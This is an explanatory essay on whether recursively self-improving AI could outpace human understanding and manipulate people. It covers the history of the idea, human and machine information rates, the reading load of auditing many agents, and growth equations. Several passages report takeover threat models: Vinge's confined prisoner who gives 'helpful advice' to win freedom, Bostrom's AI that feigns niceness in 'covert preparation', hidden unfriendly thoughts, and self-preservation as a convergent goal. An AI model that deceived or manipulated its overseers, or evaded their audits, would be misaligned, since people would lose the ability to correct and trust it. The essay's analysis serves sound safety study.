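# Recursive self-improvement of AI past human comprehension, and whether such a system could manipulate people

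## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement helps to produce the next, with or without human help. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about it since the early 1960s, mostly because of where it might lead. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The explosion might in turn produce a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some people fear that nobody could understand such a system or resist its influence. That fear rests on an argument with four premises:

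1. A machine mind is free of the biological limits on how much information a human brain can take in, process and share per second (its bandwidth).
2. A mind free of those limits could improve itself quickly.
3. Once a system had improved itself quickly for a while, people could no longer follow how it works or audit it. To audit an AI system is to examine it, its reasoning or its work to find out whether it is what its makers intended.
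4. People who cannot follow or audit a system are easy for that system to manipulate.

Therefore, people would be easy for a recursively self-improving AI to manipulate.

Manipulation here means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, usually for a purpose hidden from them. Persuasion is a broader term for changing people's beliefs or choices through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A system that changed people's minds by showing them good evidence would persuade them without manipulating them.

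The premises are not all of one type. Premise 1 is partly true by definition, since chips are not neurons and the limits of neurons do not bind them. The size of the gap is an empirical matter, and so is the question of whether machines have bottlenecks of their own. Premise 2 is empirical through and through. Faster thinking speeds up research only to the extent that thinking is what holds research up, and AI research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time to run. (Economists' growth equations turn on this point.)

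Premise 3 is partly conceptual, because "follow" can mean understanding every step of a system's reasoning or only being able to check the result. Mathematicians can often verify, line by line, a proof they could never have found. If an audit only requires checking the result, premise 3 is much harder to establish. Premise 4 is mainly a claim about human psychology, but it also has a conceptual gap. Nobody can fully follow how a strong chess program evaluates a position, but chess programs don't manipulate people. To do that, a system also needs knowledge of people and a way to reach them.

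The argument also lacks a premise. It shows at most that a system could manipulate people. To conclude that a system would do so, one has to add that it has some reason to. That reason could be an instruction from the system's operator or a goal that people happen to stand in the way of, and it need not involve malice.

### From Good to Bostrom

The worry that machines could outthink people is older than the argument about recursive self-improvement. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, he wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." The passage does not explain how the machine would get better.

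Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Turing, is usually cited for a paper of 1965, but the argument's first two premises already appear in a short essay he published three years earlier. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) pointed out that machines could link up and act as a single machine, while human committees must rely on "the slow medium of speech". Good expected electronic components to run about a million times as fast as a neuron. He proposed starting with a machine that had only a lizard's potential for intelligence. A far more expensive machine would match a human baby, and for slightly more money people could build one to match Newton as a baby. This machine would be educated, taught its own construction and asked to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good predicted that science would then undergo an "explosive"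 development, far faster than any science had seen before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The first objection to premise 2 appeared in the essay that introduced it. Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. The volume's editor added a bracketed note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

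The 1965 paper contains the definition that later writers quote, among them Vinge (1993) in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This version requires only that the machine be better than people at designing machines, whatever the reason. It doesn't depend on bandwidth, so someone who rejects premise 1 can still accept fast self-improvement on Good's grounds. Its weak point is that Good said the explosion would "unquestionably" follow without asking whether each better machine would be harder to design than the last.

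Good also came close to premise 3. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He made a similar point on a smaller scale in a note to his 1962 essay, where he wrote that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. None of this alarmed him much. He opened the 1965 abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and his one reservation was that it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His only remark on influence over people reads like a joke. He wrote in 1962 that machines could give useful political advice, provided that the advice was sensible and came in "impressive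 status-acquiring boxes".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had described the runaway growth in intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequences. Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, is the main source of premise 3. He argued that intelligence beyond the human level would create still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales, until people reached a point where "our models must be discarded". He called that point the Singularity. He thought science-fiction writers had already encountered it, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something unknowable.

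Premise 4 also appears there, in a thought experiment about confinement. A prisoner is locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. The thought experiment relies on the missing premise without stating it, because readers assume that a prisoner wants to get out.

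The prisoner in the house is an ordinary human mind running faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for a different quality of mind, which speed alone might never produce. As an example, he asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living".

The distinction between a faster mind and a qualitatively different one weakens the step from premise 2 to premise 3. A mind that is merely fast produces more reasoning than people have time to read, but a person could follow any piece of it, given the time. A mind of a different quality might make auditing impossible, but premise 1 gives no reason to expect one. A defender of the argument could either show that repeated self-improvement changes the quality of thought as well as its speed, or make the more modest claim that auditors will have too much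 to read. Vinge himself thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about minds that were merely fast. He was also less certain of the runaway than the essay's reputation suggests. He described a future in which hardware progress levels off because nobody can automate the design work behind it, and nothing ever "wakes up".

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Good's sketch into something closer to an engineering proposal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. This idea belongs to premise 2, and it came with much shorter time scales, in which an AI would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours without human help.

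Yudkowsky's book-length text also bears on premise 3. It sets out two lists of "conservative" assumptions, one for forecasters and one for designers. A cautious forecaster assumes that progress will be slow and depend on human help. A cautious designer should assume the reverse, just as an engineer plans a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. The designer's list includes "opaque cognition", the assumption that the AI would probably succeed if it tried to hide unfriendly thoughts. This is a safety margin, though it is easy to misread as a prediction. The designer should also assume a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky did think was the most likely outcome.

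He firmly rejected the idea that a machine would turn on people of its own accord. When asked whether AIs would end up serving their own goals instead of humanity's, he asked where such goals would come from. He saw selfishness as a product of evolution, a complex trait that does not appear in source code by itself. The danger he saw was that designers would get the goals wrong.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the parts of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It has the fullest statement of premise 1, a list of ten advantages of digital minds that AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Some concern hardware, especially the speed of components and of the signals between them. Others concern software and may matter more for the argument. A program can be copied exactly, and a billion copies could pool their memories every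 hour, so each would know whatever any of them had learned.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his takeover scenario. In it, a seed AI improves itself recursively and then enters a stage of "covert preparation", in which it pretends to be nice while it plans. Social manipulation is one of the skills the AI would use, which is the modern form of premise 4.

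Bostrom also argued for the missing premise. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, includes two theses about goals alongside the claim about power. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a very capable system need not have humane ones. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If both are true, a system could have a reason to manipulate people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Both theses are controversial, and neither follows from premises 1 to 4.

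The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a different part of the argument, the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compared the relation between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis asked whether it might be more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a far larger brain but no great power over mice. This objection weakens premise 4 most, because showing that a system is cleverer than people isn't enough to show that it can steer them.

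### The terms of present-day AI

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought people would train it much as they train a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. Today's AI systems fit that description fairly well.

A *model* is a very large mathematical function, usually a neural network, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it behaves. *Training* sets the weights automatically, rather than by hand. The model predicts text or attempts tasks, a program scores the result, and small changes to the weights make better results more likely. *Compute* is the amount of calculation this takes and, loosely, the stock of chips that does it.

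An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop. It can, for example, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary. *Chain of thought* is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. People can read it to audit the model, but it may not be a complete or accurate record of what produced the answer. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity. Researchers do this because engineers can see every weight in a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

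### What "self-improvement" refers to

Much confusion about recursive self-improvement comes from using one name for three processes.

In the oldest picture, a single program edits itself. LessWrong's entry *Seed AI* describes a general intelligence that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. The purest version is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Existing programs of this kind are more modest. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts them by what they change: the prompt, a store of memories and skills, the weights, or the surrounding code that tells a model when to call which tool. Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edit that surrounding code. Instead of requiring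 proof, they keep a change if it raises the score on an outside test that people chose.

In the second process, an AI model designs and trains a successor with new weights, leaving itself unchanged, and the successor then does the same. The "self" in "self-improvement" here refers to the whole line of models. Good's machine that designs a better machine is an example of this process.

The third process is a company where AI does most of the research. Agents write the code and run the experiments, while people choose the direction and review the results. Together they produce the next model, which the company uses for its next set of agents, so the company is what improves itself, if anything does.

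Current debate is about the AI-run company and how soon it might lead to a series of models that each build the next without humans. These two are easily confused. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, defines recursive self-improvement as the second, a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. But the article's evidence is about companies using AI in their research. Anthropic estimates that AI leads about 26% of its research and development, and an OpenAI employee describes AI systems that run training experiments under human direction. Scribner concludes that AI has not yet reached the threshold, and reports that some critics see little more than automated coding in these developments.

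Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, supports the critics by asking what exactly the "self" is. Code is easy to improve automatically because a program can check whether code works, but there is no such check for choosing a good research question. Salvaggio adds that agents with the same training bring little variety to the loop, and compares the likely result to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. This is a serious objection to AI systems building their successors alone, but it has less force when a company's researchers and customers keep supplying new problems and judgements.

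Zhang and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from earlier work, which distinguishes weak self-improvement from strong. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement improves the ability to improve. They say no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind, and they suspect that a system must first be able to form and use an adequate description of itself. That may well be true of a program that edits itself, but a model that helps train its successor has an easier job. It can work from the training code and the results of experiments, as human researchers do, without any insight into its own workings.

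The meaning of premise 3 also depends on which of the three is chosen. If a program edits itself, people stop being involved at the first rewrite, and their understanding of the original soon goes out of date. The staff of a company lose their understanding more slowly, if at all, because they still have the code, the experiment logs and the agents' chains of thought. The danger is that these accumulate faster than anyone can read them.

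Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A successor with new weights would not necessarily share the goals of the model that built it. If one model had a motive to manipulate people, its successor would not automatically inherit it. Each new model's training would have to produce that motive again.

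## How much faster can a machine take in, process and share information than a person?

Good's factor of a million compares electronic components with neurons, but premise 1 is about whole minds. Comparing a machine's mind with a person's requires a unit that applies to both.

The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 such answers, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A message that the receiver could mostly have guessed carries few bits, however long it is.

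### Human rates

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed the better part of a century of measurements of human behaviour. Their standard example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's throughput is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

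Slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with very little movement. A champion at memorising shuffled cards managed about 18 bits per second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft about 10. The light-sensitive cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and nobody knows why the brain uses so little of this information.

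Speech looks faster, at an average of 39 bits per second. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 speakers of 17 languages reading the same 15 short texts aloud. They multiplied the number of syllables each person spoke per second by how hard a syllable of that language is to predict, measured in bits. A Vietnamese syllable carries 8 bits and a Basque syllable fewer than 5, but people speak faster in languages with less information per syllable, so the rate varies fairly little between languages.

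Zheng and Meister estimate that a person listening to a lecture takes in only 13 bits per second. Much of the difference between this and Coupé and colleagues' estimate probably comes from how the information was counted. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it in the same word. The estimate of 1 bit per English character also accounts for grammar and meaning, which make text much easier to predict.

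*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At 1 bit per character, the average is about 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give 28 to 45 bits per second, but they cite a 1998 review that repeated a reading speed Brysbaert considers too high.

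Some neuroscientists think that these numbers leave out most of what a brain does. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, updated ten times a second. But Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, and reading an AI system's work or weighing its advice is a conscious task.

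### Machine rates

The gap is widest in hardware. A neuron in the cortex typically fires a few times a second, and Bostrom took 200 times a second as a neuron's peak. A processor runs about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times that peak. Bostrom took 120 metres per second as the top speed of a signal along a nerve fibre, while optical links between chips carry signals at close to the speed of light.

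A language model's writing speed is much closer to a person's. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Specialised chips are faster. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports up to 750 tokens a second for an OpenAI model on chips from Cerebras, which published the figure. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports that Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet are aiming for up to 3,000.

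The table converts these speeds at 0.75 words per token, five characters per word and 1 bit per character.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second | Source for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Lecturing | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Silent reading | 238 | 20 | Brysbaert |
| Claude Opus 5, writing | about 2,400 | about 200 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
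| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing | about 3,500 | about 290 | *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, writing | up to 33,750 | up to 2,800 | Er |
| Goal for Cerebras chips on Gimlet's cloud | up to 135,000 | up to 11,250 | Lagonsin |

A single copy of an ordinary model therefore writes about 15 times as fast as a lecturer talks, and the fastest service here writes about 200 times as fast. Both advantages are large, but far smaller than a factor of ten million.

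Most of the chip's speed goes into arithmetic. To produce one token, DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion of its weights, each in roughly two operations. That makes about 100 billion operations for a token that carries perhaps 4 bits. A brain's parts are much slower, but its around 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons) can all work at the same time. Claims that machines think millions of times faster than people usually compare a machine's internal computation with a person's behaviour, which is what the 10-bit figure measures. A model's behaviour also carries very little information compared with the computation behind it.

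Words per minute are an imperfect measure of thought. A model may write pages of reasoning about a problem that a person solves at a glance, or immediately answer a question that would take a person a week. Speed also trades off against ability, because larger models need more computation for every token. Er presents the Cerebras service as a way to avoid that trade-off, but it needs special hardware.

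Models have a bigger lead in taking in text. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both accept up to 1 million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, and a model can process those tokens in parallel. A person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need more than 52 hours without a break to read the same amount. These figures don't measure how well a model uses that much text.

A machine's speed can be decisive even when its judgement is no better than a person's. Zheng and Meister note that machines may play against people in StarCraft tournaments only if the organisers slow them to a human rate of action. Persuasion researchers have slowed a chatbot to human speed for a similar reason.

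### How many people would it take to read it all?

The gap grows much larger once an operator runs many copies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second without stopping:

1,000 agents × 50 tokens per second × 0.75 words per token × 60 seconds = 2,250,000 words a minute

At 240 words a minute, about 9,400 people would have to read continuously to keep up. If they worked eight-hour shifts and the agents ran day and night, the company would need about 28,000 readers, not counting cover for weekends and holidays.

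Some of these assumptions understate how many readers would be needed. If the same agents ran at the 750 tokens a second that Er reports, about 140,000 people would have to read at once to keep up. Difficult text also slows people down. Brysbaert describes a test in which students read college-level paragraphs at only 130 to 154 words a minute. At 150 words a minute, the original example requires 15,000 readers. None of these figures includes time to think about what the text means or check whether it is true.

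Other assumptions exaggerate the load. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, and much of what they write is repetitive. For some purposes, an auditor may need to read only a sample, and a program that passes a well-designed test may not need to be read at all.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how much human effort it takes to check the work of AI agents. In the model, checking a task made up of *E* decisions takes at least *c* × *E* units of effort. The constant *c* shrinks as people gain reason to trust the agents, but for any given *c*, doubling the work doubles the minimum checking effort. Human effort may stop growing with the size of the task when a machine can check the work, as with code that has automated tests or mathematics that has formal proofs.

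The example therefore supports the more modest version of premise 3, in which auditors simply have too much to read. This weakens an audit more if the dangerous part could be on a page nobody chose to read.

### Could a brain implant close the gap?

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has proposed speeding up how people communicate with computers. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018, in a passage that Zheng and Meister quote. He argued that fingers are too slow and that a direct link from brain to computer would let people become "symbiotic with AI".

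Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". People think one thing at a time, but at any moment that could be any one of perhaps a thousand things. Zheng and Meister suggest that this makes the mind feel as though it holds all of them at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence, though considering them all at once would be an enormous advantage. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which is slow enough that he could use a telephone instead.

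Existing brain-computer interfaces are slower than a healthy body, though they can be invaluable to people who cannot speak or move. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of their typist. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a commercial device that needs no surgery and found a throughput of 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second, against 4.78 to 6.37 for a mouse. Engineers may still improve these devices a great deal, so we can infer little about the ultimate limit from their current speeds.

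Whether the bottleneck is in the body or the brain matters more. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes between the signals an interface can record, the brain states a computer can decode, and what a person recognises and confirms as something they meant to say. Extra electrodes can enormously increase the amount of recorded data without making people form or confirm their intentions much faster. Jiang expects large gains at first, then diminishing returns.

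This argument is plausible but unproven. All the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies, as Jiang acknowledges, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is more pessimistic, telling Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

Musk's complaint about fingers concerns output, but people auditing AI systems would mainly need faster input. Jiang doubts that an implant could upload a physical skill such as playing the piano, because a skill depends on long training of a particular brain and body together. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain.

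An implant might even make people easier to manipulate. Jiang points out that a high-bandwidth interface could detect a preference or emotion before the person was willing to express it. An AI system with access to those signals would learn things its user had not chosen to share, while the user might understand the system no better than before.

### Copies that share what they learn

Identical copies of a neural network can also learn from different material and then pool what they have learned by exchanging weights. On Jiang's account, no implant would give people this advantage. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued that it may be the most important difference between digital and biological intelligence.

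In outline, each copy begins a training step with the same weights and a different batch of data, then calculates how its weights should change to improve its results. The copies average these changes and each applies the average, so they are identical again and all have benefited from every batch.

The method depends on the copies being identical, so that a given weight does the same job in each. No two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a synapse in one would be useless in another. People have to put what they know into sentences instead. At five characters a word and 1 bit per character, a 15-word sentence carries about 75 bits, and the listener still has to work out what to learn from it.

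DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. If each takes up 8 bits, a person reciting them at the 39 bits per second of ordinary speech would need more than 10,000 years. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because many of those bits are redundant and the copies may gain very little new knowledge from a round of averaging.

Weight sharing also helps today's agents less than Hinton's point might suggest. In March 2026, Liang noted that agents do not update their weights during a task. They only add to the text they are working with. If one of the 1,000 agents in the example finds something useful, it has to share it with the others in writing, as a person would, though they can read it far faster. Bostrom's picture of a billion copies that pool their memories every hour would require agents that keep learning after training.

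### Faster thinkers or more of them

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Faster chips could lead to speed superintelligence, while copying and weight sharing could lead to the collective form. Bandwidth alone does not produce better thinking, as Vinge's example of the accelerated dog suggested.

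For premise 2, speed may count for more than numbers. That is the central claim of *The Novelty Bottleneck* about self-improvement. Liang starts from Amdahl's Law, a rule about computers that divide a job among many processors. If a fraction *s* of the job has to happen in sequence, then *N* processors can speed it up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

The speedup from adding processors can never exceed 1/*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the work that must be done sequentially. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 10 processors make the job about 5 times as fast, 1,000 make it 9.9 times as fast, and a million make it just under 10 times as fast.

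Liang argues that insight is the sequential part of research, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. Extra copies of an AI researcher can do more of the routine work, but they cannot speed up this sequence of insights the way a faster-thinking researcher can. At 100 times human speed, a year of thinking would take less than four days, so progress could look sudden to people even if it took the machine a long series of steps.

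This conclusion depends on Liang's model and on a further assumption that many AI systems cannot find insights in parallel. The model's equations show that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task if each new kind of decision requires some effort from a person, a result Liang describes as "essentially bookkeeping". But sometimes the hard part of research is finding the right idea among thousands of candidates. A thousand copies of an AI system that each try something different should then succeed sooner than one, provided there is a reliable way to recognise success. Liang allows for this in fields such as mathematics, where machines can check the results.

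Liang also uses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if parallel effort worked on the hardest problems, laboratories would already have assigned thousands of researchers to them. But people are expensive and hard to coordinate. In Liang's illustration, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18 when AI makes each person ten times as productive, because each person has more of the others' work to integrate. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and might coordinate more easily, but they would also share the same blind spots, the lack of variety that Salvaggio objected to.

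Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that agents do not learn during a task. An agent that did learn might need less and less guidance as it worked, so that human effort grew much more slowly than the amount of work. If such agents could also pool their weights, the advantage Hinton describes would extend from training to research, and the number of agents would matter more than Liang's argument implies.

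Amdahl's Law limits fast thinkers too, when part of the work isn't thinking. Liang's model deliberately leaves out laboratory experiments, clinical trials and other delays that intelligence cannot remove. If a project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks 100 times as fast will finish it about 9 times as fast, and an infinitely fast mind only 10 times as fast. In AI research, much of the waiting is for training runs and the chips they need.

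## Can AI that improves AI lead to runaway growth?

Amdahl's Law limits how much a fast thinker can speed up a single project. In recursive self-improvement, though, each project produces a better researcher for the next one. Progress could then accelerate, hold steady or slow to a stop, depending on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next and how much harder the next one is to find. I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that the help would outweigh the added difficulty, so progress would accelerate.

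Economists have equations for this kind of feedback, which they wrote to explain how new ideas make economies grow. Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so the numbers in these equations come from research led by people.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the mathematics most fully. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts with a single quantity, *A*, which measures an AI system's capability. How fast *A* rises depends on how high it already is:

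rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *A*^*p*

The symbol ^ means "to the power of". The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the power *p* determines the shape of the curve. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| Power *p* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
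| 0 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | about 75 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | about 40 months | 41 months |
| 2 | half as long | just under 24 months | 24 months |

A power of 1 gives exponential growth, like compound interest. Below 1, growth continues but falls behind any exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and on a graph the curve rises towards a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach that point. Some limit that the equation leaves out would slow growth before then, but the equation could still describe much of the growth up to that limit.

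Most recent models get their value of *p* from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of increase of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The power λ accounts for people duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The power β stands for "fishing out", which means that ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth.

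AI changes the equation because software can supply the labour. Suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* measures how efficiently the software uses its chips. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run on the same compute, *C*. In symbols, *L* = *C* × *A*, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of increase of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

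The power is now 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the power is 1.3 and growth runs away even with no new chips. If β is 1 instead, the power is 0.8 and growth gradually slows.

Strictly speaking, this equation describes a growing number of AI researchers, not smarter ones. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure that the number of copies is what people care about. They point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

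Using one number for capability also relies on the unstated assumption that a system better at its tasks is also better at improving AI. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that this doesn't follow, since the gains could all come from weak self-improvement, in which the method of improvement itself never gets better.

### How long does each generation take?

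Ord makes two corrections to the standard picture. The smaller one is that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. This happens if *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*. For example, if *A* starts at 10 and its number of zeros doubles every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose slowly as their number grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

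The larger correction is to the assumption in Jones's equation that *A* feeds back into research at every instant. A laboratory has to finish a model before that model can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. For that to happen, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

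Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The generations last 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months, 4.1 months and so on, and the total is:

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

The tenth generation takes about two weeks, the twentieth about 10 hours and the thirtieth about 17 minutes. Infinitely many generations fit within 40 months, so *A* reaches a singularity even if each one adds only a fixed amount.

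Now suppose that nobody can build a new model in less than 3 months. The first four generations still take 30.4 months in total, but the fifth takes 3 months instead of 2.9, and every later one also takes 3. After five years the laboratory has completed 13 generations. If each model is twice as capable as the last, capability then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year. There is no singularity, no matter how fast the gains increase from one generation to the next.

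Infinitely many generations would also take forever if the time per generation fell towards zero too slowly. Suppose the generations take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. The first thousand would take about seven and a half years, and the total would keep growing without limit.

Ord finds it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. AI developers have many loops to speed up, from designing new chip-making machines, which takes decades, to rewriting the code around a model, which takes seconds. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes a system better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He therefore thinks a plausible explosion would start at the exponential pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortens the loop. Growth would then settle at a much faster exponential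 pace once the loop can get no shorter, and level off as the technology approaches its limits.

Those limits could be a long way off. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that software efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI has automated AI research. At the recent pace of roughly one factor of ten a year, that would be 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. Nobody knows where the limits are, so the estimate comes from a simulation that uses an assumed range for each quantity.

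### Diminishing returns

In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. If AI research followed the same pattern, progress might slow even as the AI workforce grew. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. Its authors include Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

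They rely on a quantity called the returns to research effort:

*r* = λ / β

If doubling the research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software, *r* is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2. Ord uses *r* for a different number, the power 1 + λ − β, written *p* above. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.6 and *p* is 1.3. Both exceed 1 only when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates.

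The central estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill, who found values between 1.2 and 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues averaged the results from the three fields, getting a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency, they calculated that progress would be ten times as fast as today about 17 months after AI research is fully automated. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

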